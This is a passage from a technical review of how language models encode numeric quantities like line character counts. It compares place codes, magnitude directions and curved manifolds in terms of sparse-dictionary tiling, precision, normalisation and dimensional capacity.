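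They also replaced each token's coordinates in the top three components with those of a token with a different value, and checked whether a probe still gave the right answer. For indentation in Gemma-2-2B, the probe's accuracy fell from 93% to 43%, whereas replacing the coordinates along three random directions made no difference. This shows that information about the quantity is concentrated in a few dimensions, though Bassi and Tomar acknowledge that the model's output may not depend on them.

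The models differed most in how their attention heads transform the averages. Bassi and Tomar compared the distances between averages before and after a head's query projection. A score of 0 means the pattern of distances stayed the same. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B and 0.33 in the Gemma models, and Qwen's heads kept the levels in order. For numbers, Qwen's score was almost as high, but its heads did not keep the order. In Qwen's middle layers, the averages also collapse onto a single component for nearly every quantity tested. Because these quantities are unrelated, the cause may be a few very large coordinates that dominate every distance measurement, rather than anything specific to indentation.

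The evidence for place codes is strong for position within a line and only suggestive for other quantities. Tables may be the best candidate among these, since Gurnee and colleagues found ringing in Haiku's representations of both rows and columns.

### Whether the dictionary makes the pieces

Every tuning curve described so far belongs to a feature that a sparse dictionary found. Averages and a principal component analysis are enough to find the curve in activation space without a dictionary. The model may therefore store a smooth curve, which the dictionary divides into ranges.

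The shape of the curve can't settle the matter because, as Kriegeskorte and Wei point out, a rotation changes the tuning curves but not the distances. Suppose there are four values and four perpendicular features, each responding with strength 1 to a different value and 0 to the others. The axes in the table are also perpendicular and span the same space, but each combines all four features.

| New axis | Response to value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
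|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Any two values are √2 apart on either set of axes. On the original axes, the representation is a perfect place code. On the new ones, A is the same for every value, B separates low values from high ones, and D alternates. A linear operation, such as an attention head's query projection, can extract the same information from both.

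A sparse dictionary's training objective favours the original bumps over the new axes, regardless of how the model uses the value. The dictionary typically requires activities to be zero or positive, and many versions also penalise their total. Ignoring signs, the activities for each value total 1 with the bumps and 2 with the new axes, where many of them are negative.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) works out what this implies for a dictionary with features to spare. Take a point at distance 1 from the dictionary's bias (the constant vector it adds to every reconstruction), halfway between two perpendicular feature directions. Rebuilding the point takes an activity of 0.71 from each feature, or 1.41 in total. A new feature aimed straight at the point can rebuild it with an activity of 1. The same argument applies to the point halfway between the new feature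 and either neighbour, with a smaller reduction in total activity. In the limit, the best dictionary has one feature for every ray, meaning every half-line out from the bias that contains data. The points on a smooth curve mostly lie on different rays, so the dictionary would split the curve into roughly one feature per point.

If the data lie along a single straight line through the bias, by contrast, Dorrell shows that one or two features are enough, however large the dictionary is. The penalty would therefore not split a magnitude direction in this position. But the same reasoning implies that it can split a straight segment that passes to one side of the bias, because the segment's points lie on different rays. This could easily happen in a real model, for instance if all tokens that carry a count also share a constant offset. Bell-shaped features are therefore not enough to show that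 a path bends, and the claim that Haiku's path bends rests on the analysis of the averages.

In a toy example, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained sparse autoencoders with 4, 8 or 24 features on points from a circle. Each feature came to cover one arc. Using more features made the arcs shorter and kept reducing the loss slightly, up to dozens of features.

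Michaud and colleagues were concerned that tiling uses up features that could have represented something else. In their model, the i-th most common concept appears with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a curve covered by n features is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, a large dictionary reduces its loss more by dividing common curves more finely than by learning rare concepts. In one simulation with a single curve, a dictionary with 100 million features learned only 3 million concepts. However, the tiling stopped when the points also varied in their distance from the centre. Nobody knows the values of α and β for real models, and they leave open whether real dictionaries behave this way.

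Other methods also produce localised tuning. In *Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks*, Sengupta, Pehlevan and colleagues (2018) studied networks of neurons that have non-negative outputs and learn to preserve the similarities between inputs, and found that the neurons developed receptive fields that tile the data. *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019) gives the ideal tuning curve for a circle as a truncated cosine, a single hump with zeros on either side. Haiku's count features also follow a roughly sinusoidal pattern as one falls and the next rises. Non-negative features may simply take this shape on a smooth curve.

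### What different dictionaries find

Theory and toy examples show only that a dictionary could create the pieces. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied what happens in practice with five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They distinguish several ways a dictionary can represent a curve. It captures the curve if a small, fixed group of features spans the curve's subspace and works together at every point. It shatters the curve if different features handle different stretches, with almost no overlap. Dilution is their term for the case in between, where many partly redundant features overlap and no compact group covers the whole curve.

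In synthetic data with known curves and surfaces, the outcome depended on how many features the autoencoder could activate at once. A low limit led to shattering, a moderate limit to capture, and a high limit to dilution. The data were the same each time, so the differences in the tuning curves came from this limit. On Llama, the autoencoders mostly diluted the curves, and good reconstructions needed many more features than the curves have dimensions.

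The features for years in Llama had localised tuning, but not always of the kind seen in Haiku. Most autoencoders learned some features for the decade and others for the final digit, which become active once every ten years. A final-digit feature responds equally to 1953 and 1963, so it can't place a year on its own. For days of the week, some autoencoder designs divided the space into features by angle and others by straight cuts. Bhalla and colleagues argue that many different tilings can represent the same curve equally well, which would also help explain why training a dictionary twice often gives different features.

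Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, went further and built dictionaries that don't have to cut curves up. Their block-sparse featurizers use groups of directions, called blocks, as basic units. The sparsity penalty or limit applies to the number of active blocks, so an active block can use all its dimensions without adding to that number. In a conventional dictionary, every dimension that a curve occupies counts toward the penalty or limit, so when the constraint is tight, it works better to cover each stretch of the curve with one direction. In a block-sparse featurizer, one block can represent the whole curve, and it counts the same as a block that represents a single point.

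Fel and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network with a well-known family of neurons that detect curved edges at different orientations. The neurons tile the full circle of orientations, and so do the features of a sparse autoencoder. A single 16-dimensional block covered the whole circle as one connected loop. They conclude that the autoencoder produces many features because of the method, not because of a property of the network.

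This is plausible for the autoencoder's features but not for the neurons, which are part of the network, apply a nonlinear function to their input, and tiled orientation before anyone trained a dictionary. In this case the network itself contains a place code. The block result also has a built-in assumption. A method that can assign a whole curve to one unit may well do so even if the network works with the curve in pieces, so finding one block can't show that the pieces are unreal.

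Five attention heads in Haiku's first layer provide some evidence of the same kind as the neurons. They supply most of the initial count, and each writes its output nearly along a single ray. The heads begin to respond at different distances from the last line break, and their outputs add up to a curve. The model therefore builds the curve from parts that cover different ranges, and these parts can be identified without a sparse dictionary. But the heads don't correspond one-to-one with the ten features, so they support the general idea of a division into ranges but not the specific division the features give.

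### One object and two descriptions

Gurnee and colleagues accept that the features and the curve are two descriptions of the same thing. Apart from reconstruction error, the activities of the ten features and the position on the curve determine each other. They still consider the tiling canonical, because dictionaries of different sizes gave very similar tuning curves, including the gradual widening. They attribute this to the line having a definite start, which fixes the place of the first feature and, through it, the rest. A tiling of a circle could begin anywhere, because a circle has no start.

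This agreement is evidence against the runaway splitting in Michaud's toy circles, but "canonical" may be too strong. For most counts, two features are active, and Dorrell's argument implies that an ideal dictionary with features to spare would lower its loss by adding another between them. The reduction may be too small to compete with what the same feature could achieve elsewhere. If neighbouring directions are 60° apart, for instance, the loss at a point halfway between them is only 15% higher than it would be if the point had its own feature. The researchers also saw some splitting. Three features covered counts of about 20 to 45, but one was active at every line width, one responded more to wide lines, and one responded mainly near the end of the line.

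The choice between the two descriptions therefore depends partly on how complex each one is. To find the edge of a line, the model compares the count with the line width. A description in terms of features has to list how each count feature interacts with each width feature, which would be up to a hundred pairs if each family had ten members. In terms of curves, an attention head rotates one curve to line up with the other, and this single transformation covers every case. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra burden of the feature description a "complexity tax".

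The curve also has drawbacks. To average the activations at each count, a researcher must already know that the model is counting characters since the last line break. Gurnee and colleagues didn't know to look for this until they saw the dictionary's features. They also say the geometric approach takes a lot of researchers' time and may not work for concepts that are hard to put on a scale.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce this burden by grouping features automatically. They looked at which features are active together and which exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active overall. Comparing the features' directions doesn't reliably show which belong together, because features that tile the same curve often point in quite different directions. On Llama, their method recovered known structures for temperature and colour, along with one they hadn't been looking for,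 which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text. They still describe the method as a workaround, because many features respond to several unrelated things, which makes the groups less distinct.

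## Precision: how well each code separates neighbouring values

How well a code separates neighbouring values depends on how far apart their activations are and how much the activations for each value vary. A transformer computes the same activations every time it reads the same text, so this variation, or noise, is between different texts that share a value. It can come from interference between features or from errors in the model's estimate of the value.

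### Speed and length

Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction. When x increases by one, v(x) moves a distance of about ‖v′(x)‖, which is the speed of the curve. Fisher information is the square of that speed, measured against the noise:

J(x) = ‖v′(x)‖²/σ²

The smallest difference an ideal observer can reliably detect is at least C/√J(x), as Kriegeskorte and Wei explain, where C depends on how reliable the observer has to be. Doubling the speed quadruples the Fisher information and halves this threshold. Adding up √J over the whole range gives

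∫ √J(x) dx = L/σ

where L is the length of the curve. Changing the spacing of the values can move precision from one part of the range to another, but the total depends only on length and noise.

For a magnitude direction, L is g(150) − g(1), so at a given noise level more precision requires a larger range of positions along u, and therefore some very long vectors. A place code can have a long path without long vectors. The ten-feature code from the running example traces a path about 11 units long between its first and last peaks, while its norm (the length of the vector) stays between 0.91 and 1.03. A magnitude direction of the same length that started at zero would reach a norm of about 11.

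The place code is more precise halfway between the peaks of neighbouring tuning curves than at a peak. Each curve is bell-shaped and flat at its peak, so at a count of 38, the feature that peaks there provides no information about small changes in the count. Only the features on either side do. Halfway between two peaks, one feature's activation falls quickly while the other's rises, and Fisher information is 3.5 times as high as at a peak.

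### What normalisation does to a line

Gurnee and colleagues use this argument to explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't store its character count on a line. With 150 counts, either the range of norms would be huge or neighbouring counts would be poorly separated. They add that normalisation makes the problem worse.

Many language models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) shows that this division is exactly a projection onto a sphere centred on the origin, before the model rescales each coordinate by a learned factor. LayerNorm, an older method, does the same after subtracting the average coordinate from each one.

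A magnitude direction can be written as v = b + gu, where b is perpendicular to u and has length h. In a real model, b would include everything else in the residual stream. Projecting v onto a sphere of radius 1 gives a point at an angle of arctan(g/h) from b, so even an infinitely long line covers only half a great circle, which has length π. A line through the origin separates values much less well, because all its positive values land on the same point.

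The projection also crowds values at the ends. If evenly spaced counts run from g = −10h to g = 10h, they cover 169 of the available 180 degrees, but neighbours at the ends are about 100 times closer together than those in the middle.

The limit of π applies to noise that enters after the normalisation, such as interference inside the layer that reads the stream. Noise already in the stream shrinks along with the signal, so in the same example it would make the ends about 10 times less precise than the middle, rather than 100 times.

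### A line and a curve for 150 values

At best, then, a line on the unit sphere can space 150 values π/149 apart, or about 0.021. Compare this with a curve in four dimensions:

v(θ) = (0.8 cos θ, 0.8 sin θ, 0.6 cos 5θ, 0.6 sin 5θ)

The curve (0.8 cos θ, 0.8 sin θ, 0.6 cos 5θ, 0.6 sin 5θ) always has norm 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. As θ runs from 0 to 2π, the curve goes once around a circle in the first two coordinates and five times around a smaller circle in the last two. Its speed is √(0.8² + (5 × 0.6)²), or about 3.10, so its length is about 19.5. If 150 values are spread evenly along it, neighbours are 0.13 apart. This is about six times as far apart as on the line, and it gives 38 times the Fisher information.

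In *Curves on Flat Tori and Analog Source-Channel Codes*, Campello, Torezzan and Costa (2013) study a family of curves that includes this one, as a way to send a number over a noisy channel with limited power. For a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, they give the average squared error as σ²/L² when noise is low, so a longer curve reduces the error. With more noise, the receiver can mistake one lap of the curve for another, which causes a much larger error.

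In the example, the distance from the vector for 42 rises to 1.30 at 57 and then falls to 0.92 at 70, so 70 is about as close to 42 as 50 is. This is the smallest distance between laps of the curve. Because the loop is closed, the vector for 150 is also right next to the vector for 1. Leaving about a twentieth of the loop unused would keep these two vectors 0.92 apart and only reduce the spacing between neighbouring values to 0.124.

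The table compares the line with the full loop. The typical errors apply when noise is too low to mix up laps, and the last row applies to an ideal observer who must choose between 42 and 70.

| | Line on the sphere | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between neighbours | 0.021 | 0.13 |
| Distance between 42 and 70 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Distance between 1 and 150 | 2.00 | 0.13 |
| Typical error when σ = 0.1, in values | 4.7 | 0.8 |
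| Chance of confusing 42 and 70 when σ = 0.3 | 17% | 6% |

Despite its fold, the curve separates even 42 and 70 better than the line does. The line does better at the extremes, where it keeps 1 and 150 as far apart as the sphere allows.

Adding laps lengthens the curve but brings the laps closer together. The curve lies on a surface with an area of about 19, and Campello and colleagues' formulas imply that the curve's length times the gap between laps, measured along the surface, equals that area. With ten laps instead of five, neighbouring values would be 0.25 apart, but the laps would come within about 0.49 of each other, only about twice that distance.

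The curve's advantage doesn't depend on normalisation. If the count is a small part of the stream, normalisation divides it by nearly the same amount whatever its value, and the relevant limit is the largest norm R the count can have. A line from −R to R has length 2R, while the same curve scaled to radius R has length 19.5R.

### The price of folding

Fisher information ignores folds because it depends only on what happens close to each value. Mutual information includes them. It measures how much an observer's uncertainty about the value falls, on average, after seeing the activation:

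I = H(x) − H(x | activation)

H stands for entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, so the result also depends on how common each value is.

Kriegeskorte and Wei illustrate the difference with two simulated neurons that encode 30 values along a straight line, a gentle curve or a hairpin, all of the same length. Total Fisher information is the same for all three shapes, at 30 with low noise and 6 with high noise. Mutual information falls as the path folds, because values on opposite sides of the hairpin become easy to confuse, especially when noise is high.

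In *Are single-peaked tuning curves tuned for speed rather than accuracy?*, Lenninger, Skoglund and colleagues (2023) call mistaking a value for a distant one a catastrophic error, as opposed to a local one. They compared simulated neurons that had one peak each with neurons that had several evenly spaced peaks. The extra peaks raised Fisher information, but the single-peaked neurons had the smaller average squared error for roughly the first 30 milliseconds of firing. After that, the multi-peaked neurons had the smaller average error, but they still occasionally made errors across much of the range, which an average can hide if they are rare enough.

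How much this matters depends on the task. A model that estimates someone's age might do better with a code that is always a little wrong than with one that is usually exact but occasionally 28 years off. For line breaks, where one character can change the answer, the usually exact code might be better. Haiku's ringing is a mild form of folding, since the similarity between counts rises again at larger gaps.

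### Narrow and wide tuning

For a place code with perpendicular features, the width of the tuning curves determines how fast the path moves. If the peaks are c apart and each bell curve has standard deviation s, the average squared speed is

√π/(2cs)

In the running example, c is 15 and s is 8, so the speed is roughly 0.086 per character. Doubling the width halves the Fisher information. Kriegeskorte and Wei explain that twice as many neurons then respond to each value, but each has half the slope and so contributes a quarter as much information.

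The tuning curves still have to cover the whole range. If s fell to 2 while the peaks stayed 15 apart, a count halfway between two peaks would barely activate either feature, and the model couldn't distinguish it from its neighbours. Narrow tuning also makes the distances between codes level off sooner, so an observer who confuses distant values is as likely to be wrong by 100 as by 50. Wide tuning separates neighbours less well, but those distances keep growing over a larger range.

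Narrow tuning is an advantage only when the features encode a single quantity. When they encode two, such as the coordinates of a location, doubling the tuning width quadruples the number of features that respond, which exactly offsets the precision lost to their shallower slopes.

### How precise a model's count is

Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe on Haiku's early activations to choose among the 150 possible character counts. Its root mean squared error was 5 characters, which they say fits with the fairly wide tuning of the count features. The linear probe's R² of 0.985 implies similar precision, since the unexplained 1.5% of the variance corresponds to a typical error of four or five characters, depending on how the counts are distributed.

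It is a little surprising that the two probes perform so similarly. If equal noise in all directions were the main limit, a probe that can use the whole curve should do clearly better than one that reads a single direction. One explanation is that much of the error is in the count itself. If Haiku miscounts 42 characters as 46, its activation will be near v(46), and a longer curve won't correct the mistake. Gurnee and colleagues didn't separate this kind of error from noise around the curve, but they found that the estimate improves with depth. The five main counting heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers raise this to 0.97.

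Miscounting could also help explain why Haiku's tuning curves widen as the count grows, since adding up more token lengths gives more chances for error. Another possible reason is that an efficient code gives more precision to common values, and low counts are more common because every line passes through 20 but only long lines reach 140. Wider tuning means shallower slopes and less Fisher information, which is a drawback for line breaking, where one character matters as much at 140 as at 20.

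Counts in other models show that a linear probe can fit well even when neighbouring values are poorly separated. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to count records scattered through a long text. When Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning first, a linear probe predicted the running count, from 1 to 10, with an R² of 0.91, but assigning each activation to the count with the nearest average was right only 46% of the time. In a related comparison, accuracy reached 98% for activations from the model's written reasoning, but there the model had numbered the records as it listed them, so the count was already in the text.

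*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) uses strings of identical items and defines a model's counting capacity as the length up to which the model usually gives the exact number. In six open-weight models, a linear readout from an early layer, rounded to a whole number, gave the exact count 69% to 96% of the time within that capacity. Beyond that capacity, the readout kept rising, but in five of the models only 30% to 50% as steeply as before. At the last layer, the readout instead fell as the true count rose.

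Dai and Fan call this a collapse. The readout may slow because larger counts are closer together. But it measures position along only one direction, chosen to fit the smaller counts. It would also slow if the counts lay on a curve that bent away from that direction, and it would fall if the curve turned back. Measuring the distances between the averages for neighbouring counts would help distinguish these explanations.

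### Logarithmic spacing

Many animals find it harder to tell 40 from 41 than 4 from 5. Under Weber's law, the smallest detectable difference is proportional to the size of the quantity. The meta-analysis *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes* finds that the law holds roughly on average, although individual studies often depart from it in both directions. A logarithmic code, g(x) = log x, with constant noise produces Weber's law because its speed is 1/x.

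In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models space written numbers logarithmically. They took groups of numbers around 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on, had the models repeat each number, and projected the activations onto their first principal component. They then divided each gap between neighbouring group averages by the gap before it. This ratio would be 10 on a linear scale and 1 on a logarithmic scale. Across six models it ranged from 0.54 to 1.33, although in Llama 3.1 8B the numbers were barely in order along this component.

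The ratio was usually higher when AlQuabeh and colleagues used partial least squares, and in Mistral 7B it rose from 1.05 to about 15. They attribute this to the method, which fits a direction to the numbers' values and so favours linear spacing. A bigger problem is that the number of digits also grows roughly logarithmically, so a model that represented only a number's length would have a ratio near 1. When they tested random letter strings of matching lengths as a control, partial least squares gave ratios between 0.88 and 0.97 in five of the six models, and the strings were mostly in the right order. The main component explained more of the variance for numbers than for letters, but the spacing alone isn't evidence that the models represent numerical size.

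Cacioli has stronger evidence from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, where he compared the distances between activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In Llama's best layers, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83–88% of the variation in distance, while differences between the numbers themselves explained 14–32%. The logarithm also explained more of the variation than the number of digits did (55–63% against 8–15%). Cacioli points out that other smooth, compressed scales would give similar results, and that the distances don't show that the model stores a single logarithm.

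Cacioli explains the spacing by how often numbers occur. In 500,000 web documents, the frequency of an integer n was roughly proportional to n^−0.77. When noise is low and uniform, a line of fixed length carries the most information if each value gets a share of the length proportional to its frequency. The spacing would be exactly logarithmic if frequency were proportional to 1/n, and Cacioli considers the exponent of 0.77 close enough to 1.

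But an exponent of 0.77 would compress large numbers substantially less than a logarithm does. It would give about 18% of the line to numbers from 1 to 10, 30% to those from 10 to 100, and 52% to those from 100 to 1,000, whereas a logarithm gives each range a third. The models compress large numbers more than this explanation predicts. Cacioli suggests that competition for space with other features may add to the compression.

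He also tested directly whether precision falls as numbers grow, with mixed results. But he defined precision as the inverse of the distance between neighbouring test numbers. A larger distance makes neighbours easier to separate, so this measure falls when precision in the Fisher sense rises. The test numbers were also unevenly spaced, with steps from 1 to 300.

Llama's and Mistral's activations were both spaced logarithmically, but the models behaved differently when choosing the larger of two amounts in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose with the ratio between the amounts, from 75% at a ratio of 1.05 to 89% at 3. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference.

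### Whether noise grows with the number

Precision depends on noise as well as on the spacing between neighbouring values. *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli* (Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli, 2024) describes sensitivity as the slope of the average response divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Weber's law can therefore come from a logarithmic response with constant noise, or from a linear response with noise that grows in proportion to the value. Measurements of how well people or animals tell values apart can't distinguish these two explanations.

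In the research on animals' sense of number and time, noise that grows in proportion to the value is called scalar variability. Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, tested for it in three models: Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 3 8B, with and without instruction tuning. He used the same 26 numbers, each in the same five sentences. For each number, he measured how far the five activations were from their average, and then estimated the exponent α in

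spread ∝ n^α

Scalar variability would give an α of 1, and constant noise would give 0. α was slightly negative in all 16 layers he examined in each model. Averaged over the layers, it was between −0.03 and −0.05 in the full activation space, and between −0.09 and −0.21 along the main axis of the number averages. Along that axis, the spread at 1,000 would therefore be about a quarter to just over half of the spread at 1. After he removed the average effect of each sentence, α in the full space was at most 0.01 below zero, so the noise was nearly constant.

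Five sentences are a small sample, and the differences between them are not random noise. Cacioli acknowledges both points but argues that 48 negative results out of 48 can't be chance. This treats the layers as independent, but each layer mostly passes on what was already in the residual stream. The spread was also larger for more common numbers, with a rank correlation of about 0.84. He suggests that common numbers appear in more varied contexts during training, which makes their activations more sensitive to context. Small numbers are also more common, so 26 numbers aren't enough to separate the effects of frequency and size.

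The results clearly rule out noise that grows in proportion to the number, but the models differ less from animals than the paper's title implies, because constant noise on a logarithmic scale already produces proportional errors. With a natural logarithm and noise of 0.2, an estimate of 10 will typically be off by about 2, and an estimate of 100 by about 20. An animal's answers could show scalar variability for the same reason. With the slightly shrinking noise that Cacioli measured on Llama's main axis, sensitivity would fall as n^−0.81 rather than n^−1, so large numbers would be a little easier to distinguish than Weber's law predicts.

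Shan and colleagues similarly found that neighbouring counts in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B became harder to tell apart as the total grew, mainly because the counts' average activations were closer together.

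## Capacity: how many dimensions each code takes and what it shares them with

A curve takes up more than one dimension, and other features may need the same dimensions. A code for a quantity with N values can take up anywhere from one dimension, for a magnitude direction, to N − 1, when every value has its own perpendicular direction. Gurnee and colleagues argue that one dimension isn't expressive enough and N are wasteful, so models use a curve in a few dimensions. They add that N perpendicular directions would handle estimation errors badly, because a count that was off by one would be as far from the correct value as a count that was off by 100.

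### Tuning width and the number of dimensions

For bell-shaped tuning, the number of dimensions depends mainly on how wide the tuning curves are. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, studied neurons with identical bell curves spread evenly around a circular quantity. To hold 95% of the variance, a flat subspace needs about

1.96/(√2πσ)

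dimensions, where σ is the standard deviation of each tuning curve as a fraction of the range. Halving the width doubles the number of dimensions. Adding neurons makes no difference once there are enough to cover the range. *Encoding of interdependent features of head direction and angular head velocity* reports the same tendency in an artificial network that tracks head direction, where groups of units with narrower tuning used more dimensions and traced longer paths.

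A σ of 0.074 gives six dimensions, the same number Haiku's character count needs to reach 95% of its variance. Over 150 characters, this σ equals a standard deviation of 11 characters, roughly in line with Haiku's features. The match is loose because a line of text isn't a circle and Haiku's tuning curves widen as the count grows. Even a thousand perpendicular features with tuning this wide would have 95% of their variance in six dimensions, so needing only six doesn't show that the model has compressed anything.

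De and Chaudhuri show that when one family of features encodes combinations of two quantities, their dimensions multiply instead of adding. If count and line width each need six dimensions, a joint code needs about 36, while two separate curves need 12 and two magnitude directions need two. A joint code for eight quantities needs more than 600,000 dimensions, even with broad tuning.

### Where ringing comes from

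When features are perpendicular and have bell-shaped tuning, the similarity between two values falls as the gap between them widens and then stays low, without ringing. Gurnee and colleagues show that ringing appears when a sharp pattern of similarity has to fit into too few dimensions. Their derivation puts the values on a circle to avoid endpoints.

We can represent 150 values with vectors of length one, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. For example, the similarity between two vectors g steps apart could be 1 − g/15 when g is less than 15, and 0 otherwise. In the 150 × 150 matrix of these similarities, each row is the row above shifted by one place.

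The eigenvectors of a matrix of this kind (the patterns that it rescales without changing their shape) are waves that complete a whole number of cycles around the circle. The eigenvalue of each wave measures how much it contributes to the similarities. Here the constant pattern (zero cycles) has an eigenvalue of 15.0, the two waves with one cycle have 14.5 each, the two with two cycles have 13.1 each, and the rest have smaller eigenvalues.

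Keeping only these five gives the best five-dimensional approximation, in the sense of the smallest squared error. If θ is the angle between two values on the circle, their cosine similarity becomes

s(θ) = (15.0 + 29.0 cos θ + 26.3 cos 2θ)/70.3

The similarity is 1 at a gap of zero and falls to 0 at a gap of about 31. It reaches a minimum of −0.22 at 44, crosses zero again at 60, and rises to 0.17 at 75, on the opposite side of the circle. In the original matrix, the similarity at these larger gaps was 0. Every wave peaks at a gap of zero and oscillates further out, and these oscillations cancel when all 150 patterns are included but not when only five are.

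Some extra similarity is unavoidable in such a small space. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a bound which implies that, for N unit vectors in k dimensions, the squared cosines between one vector and all the others must add up to at least N/k − 1 on average. For 150 values in five dimensions, that minimum is 29. Neighbours in the ideal matrix account for only 9 of this, so the other 20 must come from a wider central band or from similarity between distant values.

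In Haiku, the average activations, the probes' weight vectors and the directions of the count features all ring. Within each set, similarity falls below zero as the counts get further apart, then becomes positive again. The return to positive similarity is stronger evidence than the negative band, because subtracting the average from any set of vectors forces some of the similarities below zero. Gurnee and colleagues also compared waves with principal components, which capture the most variance possible. The waves captured at most 10% less, even though they can't account for the widening of the tuning curves.

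### A simulation with attracting and repelling points

Gurnee and colleagues also produced ringing without specifying a similarity matrix. They simulated 100 points in a closed sequence on a unit sphere in six-dimensional space. Each point was attracted to the six nearest on either side of it in the sequence and repelled by all the others, with a repulsion that weakened with distance. After every step, the simulation put the points back on the sphere. They settled into a rippled curve whose similarities showed two rings. (The published formula would make the force repulsive from the fourth neighbour on, which contradicts the description and may be a misprint.)

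Narrowing the attractive zone or adding dimensions made the curve bend and ring more. A narrower zone requires finer distinctions, since fewer values may sit close together. As the number of points grows and the zone becomes relatively narrower, the curve comes closer to filling the sphere. In three dimensions it looks like the seam of a baseball, a shape that earlier work found in representations of colours, dates and years.

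The simulation covered only three to eight dimensions, and the effect of adding dimensions must eventually stop, because with enough of them distant values can be perpendicular. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) reports this happening in small networks that compressed twelve features. Each feature tended to be active along with its neighbours on a circle, as the months do in text. With fewer than six dimensions, the networks kept the features in a ring. With six to ten, they placed the features in opposite pairs and used a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, to remove the interference. With twelve, the ring disappeared and every feature had its own perpendicular direction.

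However, Prieto and colleagues also found ordered shapes that don't depend on a shortage of space. They trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using each pair of cities only once so that no two cities were correlated. The task required the cities' coordinates, and the network's representations still contained a map. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of cities left out of its training with an R² of 0.98.

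Both causes may have shaped Haiku's curve. Its attention heads can slide the curve along itself with a linear operation, which helps the model compare the count with the line width. The wave construction allows this, but the curves from the simulation generally don't, so packing alone doesn't explain the particular curve Haiku learned.

### Leaks into other features

Ringing is interference between values of the same quantity. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls interference structural when features share dimensions because they are related, and incidental when the features are unrelated. Ringing in a count is structural, and it does limited harm because each token has only one count. An attention head can also suppress it, because the head weights scores exponentially. If a perfect match scores 10 in the example above, the rebound of 0.17 scores 1.7 and gets about a four-thousandth as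 much weight.

Incidental interference affects the two codes differently. When a layer reads a feature along some direction, it also picks up every other active feature, in proportion to that feature's value and its overlap with the direction. If a magnitude direction has a cosine of 0.05 with the direction being read, it adds 0.05 units of interference at a magnitude of 1, but 5 units at a magnitude of 100, enough to drown out a feature of strength 1. Centring a 0-to-100 scale so that it runs from −50 to 50 halves the maximum interference. Normalisation doesn't help, because it shrinks the interference and the other feature's signal by the same factor.

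If the vector for every value has the same length R, the leak can't exceed R times the cosine between the reading direction and the curve's subspace. The table compares codes whose paths are all 11 units long, so that on average they separate neighbouring values equally well. The ten-feature place code from the running example has this length between its first peak at 8 and its last at 143. The reading direction has a cosine of 0.05 with every axis of each code.

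| Code | Dimensions | Largest norm | Largest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude direction, starting at zero | 1 | 11 | 0.55 |
| Thermometer code | 135 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Place code with ten perpendicular features | 10 | 1.03 | 0.07 |
| Curve of norm 1 in six dimensions | 6 | 1 | 0.12 |

The thermometer code leaks so much here only because all its overlaps have the same sign. If the signs were random, the overlaps would partly cancel, and the leak would typically be about 0.05. The magnitude direction has only one overlap, so no cancellation is possible.

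A bounded leak is also easier to filter out. A neuron with a ReLU and a small negative bias can output zero for anything below 0.12 and still respond to a feature of strength 1, though the bias slightly reduces its response. No fixed threshold can do this when the leak may be anywhere between 0 and 5.

A model can also read a feature along a different direction from the one that represents it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) points out that two features with overlapping directions can still be perfectly readable, because the direction used to read one only has to be perpendicular to the direction that represents the other. To ignore a quantity completely, the reading direction must be perpendicular to the whole subspace in which the quantity varies. That is one restriction for a magnitude direction and six for Haiku's curve, so the magnitude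 direction is easier to isolate, although it leaks more when it shares its dimension.

Garg and colleagues also calculate how many dimensions linear reading requires when features share them. They assume values lie between −1 and 1 and at most k of the m features are active at once. If every overlap is below ε/k, the other active features add a total error of less than ε to each reading, and a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough. They prove that no arrangement can do much better. If one feature's value can reach 100, its overlaps must be 100 times smaller to keep the same guarantee.

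The codes also add different numbers of active features to k. A magnitude direction adds one, Haiku's count features add two or three, and a thermometer code for 150 values adds up to 149. If 50 other features are active, two more raise k² by 8%, and 149 more raise it almost sixteenfold. The last figure overstates how many dimensions the thermometer code needs, because the guarantee covers every combination of k features and the code uses only 150 combinations.

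### Quantities that are always active

Sharing dimensions works only if the features that share them are rarely active together. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two on/off features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. A ReLU can read either of them, but when both are active they cancel and the model sees neither. If each is active with probability p, independently of the other, the R² for each is

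1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 0.99 when p is 1%, 0.57 when it is 30%, and 0 when it is 50%.

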